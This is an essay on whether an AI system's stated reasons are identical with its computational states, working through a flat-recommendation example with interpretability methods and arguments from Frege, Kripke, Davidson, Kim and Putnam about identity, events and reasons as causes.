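# Whether an AI system's stated reasons can be identified with its computational states

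## Stated reasons, reason states and computational states

When a user asks an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude why it recommended a product or refused a request, it can give a reason in much the same words a person would use. Engineers can describe the same episode as a long series of multiplications and additions inside a neural network. Philosophers have long argued over how people's reasons relate to what happens in their brains. Language models raise the question again for systems whose internal computations researchers can record number by number.

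Suppose a woman asks a language model to choose between two flats, giving it both listings and her office address. Flat A is fifteen minutes from the office and costs £900 a month; flat B is forty minutes away and costs £1,050. The model recommends A. When she asks why, it answers, "Because it is nearer your work." The model doesn't mention that A is also cheaper. Suppose also that researchers have a full record of the numbers that passed through the network during the conversation.

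The model's answer is a *stated reason*, the explanation a system gives for an answer or action, either when asked or while thinking aloud. The researchers recorded *computational states*, the values that a program or network holds at given moments. Understanding how the two could be related requires some knowledge of how the network runs.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the process by following one token through a transformer, the type of network behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. The model first replaces the token with a list of numbers, its embedding. This list contains nothing about the surrounding words, so "bank" gets the same numbers whether it means a riverbank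 or a financial institution. The model then adds numbers that encode the token's position and sends the list through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately. After the last block, the model turns the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and samples one token. The model adds this token to the text and repeats the procedure to produce the next one.

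The layers add to the list and never overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, put this as an equation. If $h_\ell$ stands for the lists at all positions after block $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the running total once the attention layer has made its addition. At any depth, then, the lists equal the original embeddings plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much any one component put in.

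In the flat case, the important moment comes just before the network produces "A". The travel times and rents appear much earlier in the text. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. A head computes one vector from the current position (a query) and compares it with a vector from each earlier position (a key). The better the match, the more of that earlier position's content the head adds to the list at the current position. After some layers, the list at the final position may reflect that A is nearer, that A is cheaper, both, or some blend that has no name.

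An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the toy example of a three-neuron network whose average activation for texts about cats might be [0.8, 0, 0.35], which corresponds to a point, and a direction, in three-dimensional space. Real layers have thousands of dimensions. Activations differ from weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one user to the next. The computational state includes all the values the system holds at the time, not just a single activation.

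The network has already produced its recommendation, "A", when the woman asks why, and the word "nearer" in its explanation comes from later passes with their own activations. Attention gives those passes access to what the network computed at earlier positions, so the explanation can depend on the state that led to the recommendation. But the architecture does not guarantee that it does. The listings are still in the text, and anyone could write "because it is nearer your work" from them alone.

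### What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write out an entire model as a single mathematical function and still have no useful account of why it behaves as it does in a particular context. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such accounts. Barez and colleagues define the field as the study of a model's internal computations, meaning its activations and the parameters that produce them, in relation to its behaviour. Researchers aim to find which parts of the computation cause the behaviour, and how.

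A network can contain information that it does not use. Suppose researchers train a small classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the activations whether A is nearer than B, and the probe is almost always right. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of result to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. To learn whether nearness affected the recommendation, researchers have to *intervene* by setting some of the activations from outside and checking whether the output changes.

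The best-known example combines both kinds of evidence. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned, in several languages, or shown in pictures. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the pattern reached its strongest values only for that bridge, and that when the researchers amplified it, the model steered conversations on any subject back to the bridge. Interpretability researchers call such patterns *features*, and many of them regard a feature as a direction in the space of activations.

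People disagree about how much of a network's computation can be interpreted. For some years the common view was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which makes single neurons nearly useless for explaining what a network does. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire challenged that view. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, his team estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) have one main function, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers this an important update but rejects claims that interpretability is nearly solved.

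Even a neuron with one clear function falls short of being a reason. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one genuine causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. When both distance and price favour A, for example, it may find the pathway for only one of them. They also allow that a network may use concepts that people have no words for. The field also has no agreed standard for when an analysis is complete. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning (2026)* notes that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

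### Attitudes and their contents

Philosophers usually describe the states behind action as *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending that something is the case. An attitude is distinct from its content. The woman can believe that A is nearer her office, hope that it is, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and the content is the same each time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides attitudes into two broad groups by how they relate to the world. A belief is supposed to match the world and is mistaken if it doesn't. A desire sets a condition that the world may or may not come to meet.

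In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, and shows why a list of active concepts would not be enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, in the flats example, activity in a feature for *distance* would leave open whether the network represents A as nearer or farther away, and whether that counts for A, against it, or not at all. Chalmers also separates attitudes active at a given time, which in a neural network would lie in the activations, from standing ones, which would lie in the weights. A general tendency to favour short commutes would be a standing attitude, while whatever happened on the day of the recommendation would be an active one.

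A *reason state* is the state of a system, if there is one, of treating some consideration as a reason and acting on it. This requires more than a belief. A model could represent A as nearer but give that fact no weight, as someone who works from home might.

Philosophers disagree about what "treating as a reason" involves, and therefore about how much more the account requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes one view on which an agent must believe that the consideration favours the action, and another on which the consideration need only *seem* to favour it, in something like the way a stick in water seems bent. Some philosophers drop the requirement, on the grounds that animals and small children may act for reasons without any idea of an action's being good. A language model will more easily meet a less demanding version of the account.

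### Three uses of the word "reason"

The word "reason" is itself ambiguous, with at least three uses. It can mean a consideration that favours an action, the consideration on which the agent acted, or whatever explains why the action took place.

Sometimes the same consideration favours an action, is what the person acts on, and explains the action. Alvarez (2008) gives the example of someone who eats more spinach because they need iron. The need for iron favours eating spinach, and the person acts on it. When the person is mistaken, one consideration may not fill all three roles. In an example from Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, Erin leaves the room because she wrongly thinks the meeting is over. She acts on the consideration that the meeting is over, but since it has not ended, its end can neither favour her leaving nor explain it. The natural explanation is that she *thought*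 it had ended. Hieronymi points out that this explanation is about Erin's psychology, whereas the reason Erin would give is about the meeting.

The same can happen with the flats if the model has got the bus times wrong and A is really the farther of the two. "Because it is nearer your work" is then false, and A's nearness cannot favour A or explain anything. The model may still have acted on the supposed nearness, in which case the explanation is that it treated A as nearer. Or the explanation may be something else, such as a tendency to pick whichever flat the user lists first. That tendency would explain the recommendation, but it would not favour it, and the model would not have taken it into account. *Making AI Intelligible (2024)* asks which of these uses of "reason" explainable AI should adopt. A company that promises "the reasons for the decision" could mean any of them, and the difference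 matters to a customer who has been refused a loan.

A person can see two good reasons for doing something and act on only one, but it is hard to say what acting on only one consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for a closely related notion, the outcomes an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. By this test, a model that chose flat A intended a short commute if it would rate the flats equally were flat B also within fifteen minutes of the office. But B still costs £150 a month more, so a model that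 weighs both commute and rent would still prefer A, and this first version of the test wrongly implies that it did not intend a short commute.

Ward and colleagues repair the definition by testing sets of outcomes. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that would make the alternative just as good, and no smaller part of that set would be enough. For a system that weighs both commute and rent, the set is a short commute and a low rent, and the stated reason is only one of the two.

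Researchers could try this by editing the listings, without examining the network's internals. But the basic definition refers to the agent's own beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues show that a purely behavioural version agrees with it only if we assume the agent is robustly optimal, which is a lot to assume of a language model choosing flats.

### What could be the same thing as an activation

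Four things in the flat case are easy to run together.

| | In the flat case | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Because it is nearer your work" | A string of tokens |
| Consideration | That A is nearer the office than B | A fact or proposition about two flats and an office |
| Reason state | Treating A's nearness as a reason to recommend A, and recommending A on that basis | A state of the system, if it has any such state |
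| Activation | The numbers in a given layer just before the network produced "A" | A vector, and part of the computational state |

People who ask whether a model's reason "is" a pattern of numbers often have the consideration in mind, which is the wrong sort of thing to be a pattern of numbers. That A is nearer the office was true before anyone switched the model on, and it will stay true after the researchers delete their files. The woman and a friend who reads the listings in Portuguese can both take it into account without sharing any activations.

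On the classical view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Gottlob Frege, propositions are abstract objects with no causal effects. Activations do have causal effects, since changing one can change what the network does next, so if considerations are propositions, they are not activations. Other philosophers hold that considerations are facts, but a fact about two flats and an office is not a list of numbers in a computer's memory either. An activation may well represent the fact that A is nearer, but it is not the same thing as that fact.

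Hieronymi has a further argument against treating the state, rather than the consideration, as what counts in favour of acting. If beliefs counted in favour of acting, making our beliefs more accurate would not improve our information about what we have reason to do. But correcting the garbled bus times plainly would improve the model's information about which flat to recommend. The distance is therefore what favours A, and the model's internal state matters as its way of registering the distance, well or badly.

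The sentence is no better a candidate. A simple program could print "because it is nearer your work" in reply to every question about housing without having a state of treating nearness as a reason.

The remaining candidate for identity with a computational state is the reason state. Unlike the consideration, it would belong to the system, begin at some time and affect what the system does. Activations also have these properties. Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, hold that the reasons people act on are themselves mental states. On their usage, "reason" refers to the reason state rather than the consideration, but the reason state is still the candidate.

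There may be no such state. *Asymmetric Communication (2026)* describes a sceptical view in the debate on moral agency, that current AI systems act at most *in accordance with* reasons and never *for* them. On that view, the model recommended the flat that the reasons favour much as a calculator gives the sum that arithmetic requires. *Against Coercion (2026)*, by contrast, suggests that current language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons, and that a weak form of it is enough. The flat case alone cannot decide between these views, because both sides expect the same recommendation and the same polite sentence afterwards.

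Two questions follow. Is the reason state the same thing as some computational state? And does the stated reason explain the behaviour? The second needs careful reading, because the woman got her explanation after the recommendation, and a later sentence cannot have produced an earlier choice. What it asks is whether the consideration that the sentence names is the one the model acted on. (When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the sentence also becomes part of the input and can have effects of its own.)

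Answering one question does not settle the other. Suppose the model acted on price, and its state of treating price as a reason is identical to a certain pattern of activations. The identity claim is then true, but "because it is nearer your work" is still the wrong explanation. Or suppose the model did act on nearness, but in a thousand similar conversations the network reaches its answer through a different pattern of activations each time. The woman has then received a correct explanation, but the researchers have no single kind of activation to identify with the reason.

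## What it takes for two descriptions to pick out one state

Suppose researchers trace the recommendation of flat A to a pattern of activation, $v$, in one of the network's middle layers just before it produced "A". They propose that the network's holding $v$ at that moment was the same state as its treating nearness as a reason. The proposal concerns the network's holding $v$ on that occasion, rather than $v$ itself, because the same list of numbers could occur in other conversations. A natural objection is that these can't be the same state, because "holding $v$" and "treating nearness as a reason" don't mean the same thing.

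Two descriptions can differ in meaning and still pick out the same thing. Frege illustrated this in 1892 with the evening star and the morning star, which philosophers usually call Hesperus and Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. It is obvious that Hesperus is Hesperus, but it took astronomy to establish that Hesperus is Phosphorus, even though both sentences relate one planet to itself. Frege explained the difference by distinguishing an expression's *reference*, the thing it stands for, from its *sense*, the way it presents that thing. A true identity statement is informative when its two expressions have the same reference but different senses.

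"Treating nearness as a reason" picks out a state by a consideration and what the system does with it, while "holding $v$" picks out a state by values that researchers recorded. Reflecting on the two phrases won't show whether they pick out the same state, just as reflecting on the names of the stars could not have replaced looking at the sky.

### Identities that are both discovered and necessary

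It is tempting to think that whatever people had to find out by investigation might have been otherwise. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argues that for identity this is a mistake. His proof has two premises. Everything is necessarily identical with itself. And by *Leibniz's law*, if $x$ and $y$ are one thing, whatever is true of $x$ is true of $y$. Since $x$ has the property of being necessarily identical with $x$, $y$ must have that property too. With $\Box$ for "necessarily", the conclusion is

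$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\bigl(x=y \rightarrow \Box(x=y)\bigr).$$

A counterexample would have to be a pair of things that are identical but might not have been. Two distinct objects aren't identical, and an object couldn't have been distinct from itself, so neither kind of pair is a counterexample.

Some identity sentences are still contingent. Benjamin Franklin was both the inventor of bifocals and the first Postmaster General of the United States, but someone else might have invented bifocals, and "the inventor of bifocals" would then have picked out that person. Names such as "Hesperus", according to Kripke, are *rigid*, meaning that they refer to the same thing in every possible situation we use them to describe. It seems that Hesperus might have turned out not to be Phosphorus only because someone with exactly our evidence could have been giving those names to two different planets.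 The names would then have stood for other things, but Venus would still have been identical to itself.

Soames (2015), in *Kripke on Mind Body Identity*, applies this to a single mental state. He names his current headache H, and a neuroscientist names the stimulation of one of his nerve fibres C-Stim. If H is C-Stim, then H is necessarily C-Stim. Likewise, if the model's reason state is its holding $v$, that particular state could not exist without that particular holding of $v$.

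Critics can use this to argue against identifying reasons with computational states. Suppose the researchers had retrained only the later layers, so that those layers ignored $v$. The network would still have held $v$ on reading the listings, but nearness would have had no effect on its output. So it seems the network could have held $v$ without treating nearness as a reason. Kripke uses a similar possibility to argue that pain isn't the firing of certain nerve fibres. He argues that a pain is essentially a pain, so if the firing could have occurred without any pain, it isn't the pain. We can't explain this possibility away as we did with the planets, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

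The objection has less force for reason states, since they aren't defined by how they feel. One could also hold that "the state of treating nearness as a reason" works like "the inventor of bifocals", in that it picks out a state by something the state did but might not have done. Kripke finds the corresponding view of pain absurd, because it implies that the very pain someone has now could have existed without being a mental state. It is much easier to accept that a pattern in a network could have existed without being a reason state. Anyone who can't accept this can instead enlarge the candidate to include the later layers that respond to $v$.

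### Leibniz's law and the masked man

Leibniz's law lets us refute an identity by finding a property that one thing has and the other lacks. Oberlin College's *Some Arguments for Dualism* states the law with its converse, that things with all their properties in common are identical. A refutation needs only the half that Kripke uses, that identical things share all their properties.

People often misapply Leibniz's law. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives an argument suggested by Descartes: I cannot doubt that my mind exists, but I can doubt that my brain exists, so my mind is not my brain. The handout also gives an argument of the same form: I cannot doubt that the masked man is before me, but I can doubt that my father is before me, so the masked man is not my father. The form is invalid because both premises could be true even if the masked man is my father.

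The words "I cannot doubt that" cause the trouble because they create an *opaque context*, a sentence frame in which replacing one name for a thing with another can make a true sentence false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives an example from the comics. Lois can think that Clark Kent is lovely without thinking the same of Superman. But if she is smaller than Clark Kent, she is smaller than Superman, whatever she thinks.

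"The model reported that" is opaque too. In the flat case, the model reported that nearness mattered but did not report that $v$ was active. Concluding from this that nearness mattering to the model and $v$ being active are two different states repeats the masked-man fallacy, since the model may have described the state in the only terms it had. The argument's failure is not evidence that they are the same state, either.

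Talk of reasons and intentions is full of such frames. In an example from Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Oedipus intentionally strikes a rude old man who, unknown to him, is his father. He strikes only one blow, but he doesn't intentionally strike his father. Similarly, flat A is both the nearer flat and the cheaper one, so the model's recommendation of the nearer flat was also its recommendation of the cheaper one. It may still have recommended A because it was nearer and not because it was cheaper.

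To refute the identity, researchers need to find a difference between $v$ and the reason state in a property that doesn't depend on how either is described. One such property is when the state occurs. If $v$ first appears while the model is composing its explanation, it can't be the state that led to "A". Another is where the state occurs, so a pattern in a copy of the model that is serving someone else is not this model's reason state. Causes and effects matter most in practice. If researchers rewrite the listings and find that $v$ changes with the rents but never with the travel times, it has the wrong causes for a state of treating *nearness* as a reason. Researchers could also overwrite $v$ with values from a conversation in which the flats were equally far away. If the model recommends A as firmly as before, $v$ probably had no effect on the choice. This evidence is limited, because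 another part of the network may take over when researchers disable $v$.

### Causing and explaining

Davidson holds that if one event caused another, it did so under every description of either, so "caused" is not opaque. John Stuart Mill thought that when a man slips on a ladder and dies, the slip is only part of the cause, because the man's weight contributed as well. Davidson replies that if the man weighed twelve stone, his fall was the fall of a twelve-stone man, whether or not anybody mentions his weight. A description that omits his weight still picks out the whole fall. Davidson writes that we must "distinguish firmly between causes and the features we hit on for describing ...".

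Explanation does depend on how events are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that brings down a bridge. If the explosion was the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event caused the collapse. But that answer wouldn't help someone who asked why the bridge fell. Davidson says that "caused" relates events, while "causally explains" relates statements. When people say that a structure collapsed because a bolt gave way so *suddenly*, he takes them to be explaining, even if they use the word "caused".

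If the model's treating nearness as a reason was its holding $v$, then both descriptions pick out the same cause of the recommendation. If the researchers recorded that event last Tuesday, then "the event the researchers logged last Tuesday" picks it out too. The effect also has more than one description. Davidson remarks that Jones can apologise by saying "I apologise", and that in the circumstances his saying it *is* his apologising. In the same way, the network's producing the token "A" was its recommending the first flat.

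These causal statements are all true, but they don't explain equally well. The woman learns why she got the recommendation from hearing that the model treated nearness as a reason, but she learns nothing from hearing about $v$. An engineer who knows what the later layers do with $v$ may learn a good deal from hearing about it, such as which changes to the network would have produced "B". Nobody learns anything from hearing about last Tuesday's log entry. So the failure of "$v$ was active" to answer the woman's question doesn't count against the identity, and the identity, if true, wouldn't make the two answers interchangeable.

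An explanation can also be empty because of how it describes the cause. Davidson notes that "the cause of $b$ caused $b$" follows logically if $b$ had a cause. Researchers who rename $v$ "the nearness-reason feature" risk giving a similarly empty explanation. "It chose A because its nearness-reason feature was active" sounds like the explanation the woman wanted, but without independent evidence of what $v$ responds to, it sounds that way only because of the label.

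According to Davidson, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that an event causes something *as* an event of a certain sort makes no more sense than saying that one thing weighs less than another *as* belonging to some sort. Many philosophers find this view of causation hard to believe. Surely the bomb brought down the bridge because of its force and not its news value, and that seems to be a fact about causation, however anyone explains it. Kim's exclusion argument, on which a sufficient physical cause leaves nothing for a distinct mental cause to contribute, raises the same worry.

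### Types, tokens and realizers

The proposal about $v$ concerns one network on one occasion. It is easy to confuse with other claims about how reasons and activations are related.

| Claim | In the flat case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | $v$ is active when, and only when, this model treats nearness as a reason | Cases in which one occurs without the other |
| Token identity | On this occasion, the model's treating nearness as a reason was its holding $v$ | A difference in time, place, causes or effects |
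| Type identity | Treating nearness as a reason is holding $v$, in every instance | One system that treats nearness as a reason without holding $v$ |
| Realization | Holding $v$ filled the role that defines treating nearness as a reason, a role other states could fill | Evidence that $v$ did not fill the role |

Two states can be perfectly correlated without being identical. If a pattern in one layer always produces a certain pattern in the next, and each can be perfectly predicted from the other, they are still distinct because they occur in different layers and one causes the other. The psychologist E. G. Boring wrote in 1933 that a perfect correlation is identity, but he meant events that always occur at the same time and place, with no difference between them.

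Type identity became a leading theory of mind in the 1950s. In 1956 U. T. Place compared the claim that consciousness is a brain process with the claim that lightning is an electrical discharge. We recognise lightning by looking and electrical discharges by experiment, and the words differ in meaning, but nobody infers that they are two different things. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view of sensations in 1959, relying on Frege's distinction. In 1966 David Lewis argued that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Some physical state has that role, so the mental state is that physical state. The same argument applies to the flats. If a reason state is whatever takes in the travel times and shifts the recommendation towards the nearer flat, and holding $v$ does that in this network, then holding $v$ is the reason state.

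Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mental states are *multiply realizable*. If pain is one type of brain state, every creature that can be in pain must be capable of that brain state. But an octopus can presumably be in pain, and its nervous system is very unlike ours. It would be surprising if octopuses and humans shared the same physical state. A single creature in pain without that state would refute the theory.

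The objection is even stronger for activations. A list of 4,096 numbers can't occur in a layer that produces lists of 8,192. Even two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting values, can use different patterns to do the same job. If a second network or a person ever treats nearness as a reason without holding $v$, then treating nearness as a reason is not, in general, the same as holding $v$.

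Defenders of type identity reply by limiting each identity claim to a particular kind of system. Temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and this remains true even though temperature is something else where there are no molecules. In 1980 Lewis similarly said that pain may be one physical state in humans and another in Martians. The claim about the flats would then be that treating nearness as a reason *in this model* is holding $v$. Researchers can test this by looking for $v$ across many conversations about housing, commuting and similar topics.

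How far the kind can be narrowed depends on how the network works. If the network uses $v$ every time, a kind restricted to that network is legitimate and useful. If it uses a different pattern in every conversation, the kind covers only a single case, and type identity becomes token identity. The narrowing also depends on what counts as the same pattern, since two activations will rarely match exactly. In W. V. Quine's example, two bushes trimmed alike have the same shape if we ignore the differences between their twigs.

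A computational description is more abstract than a description of chips and voltages, so reasons might correspond to computations even if they don't correspond to hardware. Putnam once thought that mental states were functional states of this sort. He later turned his own argument against this view, saying that different computational kinds could realize the same mental kind.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a kind of AI system in which realization is unusually easy to see. These systems, called language agents, surround a language model with software for storing observations and making plans. The agents in a simulated town called Smallville, for example, keep their observations as English sentences in a "memory stream". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that having a sentence in the stream is the best candidate for believing its content. One agent started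 with the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party, then invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The stored sentences influence behaviour only because the software feeds them to the model when it plans. The same sentences in a file that the software never opened would realize nothing, and an engineer could give entries in another format the same role. A bare language model has no such files, so researchers have to find out what, if anything, fills the role.

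Philosophers disagree about what follows from finding the state that fills a mental state's causal role. For Lewis, that state is the mental state. Others say the mental state is the state of having *something or other* that fills the role, which is not the same as having this particular filler. Davidson accepts token identity but rejects type identity, a position he calls anomalous monism. Hemmo and Shenker (2021), in *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism*, argue that this position is unstable and leads either back to some form of type identity or to dualism about the tokens. Whether token identity can hold without type identity depends partly on what makes an event the event it is.

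### When two events are one

Davidson's original answer, from 1969, was that events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and the same effects. For events $e$ and $f$, with $z$ ranging over all events,

$$e=f \iff \forall z\,\bigl[(z \text{ caused } e \leftrightarrow z \text{ caused } f)\wedge(e \text{ caused } z \leftrightarrow f \text{ caused } z)\bigr].$$

This definition doesn't depend on how anyone describes the events. The model's treating nearness as a reason and its holding $v$ are one event if the travel times caused both, both caused the recommendation, and they share all their other causes and effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* explains that the definition is circular. Causes and effects are themselves events, so to tell whether $e$ and $f$ have the same causes, we must already be able to tell when events are the same.

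Davidson eventually accepted the criticism and adopted instead the condition that events are identical if and only if they occupy the same place at the same time. He had earlier supplied the standard counterexample himself, a metal ball that grows warmer and rotates through 35 degrees during the same minute. The warming and the rotation occupy the same place at the same time, but most people would count them as two events.

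This problem is acute in networks, because a single activation can carry information about both distance and price. If the model treated both as reasons, and both states lay in that activation, they would share a place and a time, so by Davidson's later condition they would be one event. That would erase the distinction the woman was asking about. His earlier condition keeps the two states distinct, because changing the rents would affect one and changing the travel times would affect the other. That condition may be circular as a definition, but it still works as a test. One difference in causes or effects refutes an identity, while agreement across many interventions supports it without proving it.

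Jaegwon Kim's account is much stricter. Kim (1976), in *Events as Property Exemplifications*, takes an event to be an object's having a property at a time, and he counts states as well as changes. He writes $[x,P,t]$ for the event of $x$'s having $P$ at $t$, and gives the condition

$$[x,P,t]=[y,Q,t'] \iff x=y,\ P=Q \text{ and } t=t'.$$

Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him. Davidson holds that the stabbing was the killing, since this particular stabbing resulted in a death. Kim counts them as two events, because being a stabbing and being a killing are different properties.

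In the flat case, both descriptions concern the same network at the same moment. On Kim's condition, they then pick out one event only if treating nearness as a reason is the same property as holding $v$. This is the question of type identity again. If another network treats nearness as a reason without holding $v$, the properties differ, and so do the events in this network. Someone who has given up type identity because of Putnam's argument therefore can't keep token identity, unless they narrow the property, as Lewis narrowed pain, to treating nearness as a reason in the way this network does.

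Critics think that Kim's condition implies implausibly many events. If Sebastian strolls through Bologna at a leisurely pace, the condition seems to imply that there are two events, a stroll and a leisurely stroll. Kim's preferred reply is that the two are different but not entirely distinct, because the leisurely stroll somehow includes the stroll. Jonathan Bennett thinks that Kim has confused events with facts. That Brutus stabbed Caesar and that Brutus killed Caesar are two facts, but it doesn't follow that there were two events. In *Précis of Events and their Names*, Bennett (1991) keeps Kim's idea that an event is an instance of a property but denies that this settles which phrases can name the same event. On Bennett's view, "treating nearness as a reason" could name an instance of holding $v$, even though the phrase expresses a different property.

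The choice between these accounts affects what an experiment can show. Suppose that every intervention on $v$ came out as the identity claim predicts, with the right timing, causes and effects. This would be good evidence of a single state under Davidson's causal condition, but someone who follows Kim could accept every measurement and still count two states, merely because some other network does the same job with different numbers.

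## Whether the reason acted on must be a cause

Most of the tests for whether the model's holding $v$ was its reason state look for causes and effects. They would be irrelevant if acting for a reason had nothing to do with causation, and many philosophers in the 1950s thought it didn't.

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything (Candlish and Damnjanovic 2010, *Reasons, actions, and the will*). They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone else to overturn this consensus. *Causalism*, the view that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation, is now so widely accepted that people often treat it as obvious.

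### Making sense of an action

Davidson's opponents mostly followed the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. They held that a reason explains an action by showing what the action amounts to. In an example from A. I. Melden, a driver approaching a turn raises his arm. Once we learn that he was signalling, we understand what he did without having to learn what went on inside him beforehand. On this view, "because it is nearer your work" would present the recommendation of flat A as advice about commuting. A record of the activations would answer a different question, and it would be pointless to ask which activation was the reason.

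Melden also argued that reasons *couldn't* be causes. Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, traces this logical-connection argument to a requirement that Melden took from Hume. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A cause must be distinct from its effect, so we must be able to describe each without mentioning the other.
2. We can't describe a reason for an action without mentioning the action, because it is a reason *for* that action.
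3. So a reason is not a cause of the action it is a reason for.

The notion of a reason state seems to invite this argument, because the model's reason state includes recommending A *on the basis of* its nearness, and a state that includes the recommendation can't cause it. But that rules out only the whole state as the cause. One part of it, the model's treating nearness as counting in favour of A, could still be the cause. The words "on the basis of" then refer to the disputed relation between that part and the recommendation.

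Davidson replies that Melden confuses events with descriptions of events. When we say that an injured man was burned, we redescribe his injury in terms of its cause, but the cause is still a cause. A cause and its effect must be distinct, but their descriptions can be logically connected. A reason is also distinct from the action, since someone can want to turn on a light and never do it.

How a cause is described does affect how much we learn. We learn little from hearing that something dissolved because it was water-soluble, since being water-soluble is just being apt to dissolve in water. Davidson says it would be far more interesting to hear that the cause was a crystalline structure that only experiment had connected with dissolving. The flat case has both kinds of description, since "treating nearness as a reason to recommend A" mentions the recommendation and "holding $v$" does not.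 If both phrases pick out one state, that state has a description of the kind Melden required. His argument therefore refutes the identity claim only if we assume from the start that the claim is false.

Glock thinks that Davidson's replies succeed but that a weaker version of the argument survives them. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". If someone never tries to get a thing when nothing prevents them, that is evidence that they don't want it, and this connection is part of what "wanting" means. Likewise, if a model never favoured the nearer of two otherwise equal flats, we would have grounds for denying that it treated nearness as a reason, whatever its activations looked like. This limits which states could be reason states but, as Glock says of the human case, it doesn't prevent them from being causes.

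### Two reasons and one "because"

Davidson's own account starts from what he calls a *primary reason*, which consists of a favouring attitude ("pro attitude") towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Favouring attitudes include desires, moral views, social conventions and passing whims. Someone can have one without judging the action worth doing, like Davidson's imagined man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be a good idea.

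The belief must concern the action under a particular description. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch to turn on the light and thereby alerts a prowler that he is home. This is all one action, but wanting light is his reason for flipping the switch, not for alerting the prowler. In the flat case, the primary reason would be a favourable attitude towards recommending flats with short commutes and a belief that A is such a flat.

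The model may have a second primary reason too, because A is also cheaper. Suppose it favours recommending cheap flats, believes that A is the cheaper one, and yet recommends A only because it is nearer. Both considerations count in favour of A and both make the recommendation reasonable. So what makes "because it is nearer" true and "because it is cheaper" false? This is Davidson's challenge to anyone who thinks that reasons explain without being causes. It can be set out in four steps, adapted from a version by Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*:

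1. An agent can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason.
2. So when we say that an agent acted *because* of a reason, we mean more than that the agent had the reason and that it favours the action.
3. The best candidate for what more we mean is that the reason caused the action.
4. So the reasons that explain actions are probably causes of them.

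The same gap appears in Melden's example. The driver had a reason to raise his arm and did raise it, but he might have done so to wave to a friend.

Some philosophers reject the first step because they doubt that an agent who has two reasons ever acts on just one of them. Even if they are right about people, a network that fits the first step is easy to describe. Its middle layers could encode both the rents and the travel times while its later layers used only the travel times.

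People can also be wrong about which of their reasons moved them. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and wants to spare him pain, but also wants him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely name the kinder motive and be mistaken. Davidson accepts that people usually know their reasons without evidence, but he denies that this makes them infallible or prevents reasons from being causes.

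The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is an inference to the best explanation. A rival account can block it by offering something other than causation that picks out the reason acted on. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects instead that calling explanations by reasons "causal" does not help explain how we determine which reasons we act for. This seems right for people, since we find out by asking them and watching what else they do, without inspecting the causes directly. Researchers who study a network are better placed, because they can intervene on a candidate state and observe the effect on the output. But they must first decide which state counts as treating nearness as a reason, and causalism does not help them do so.

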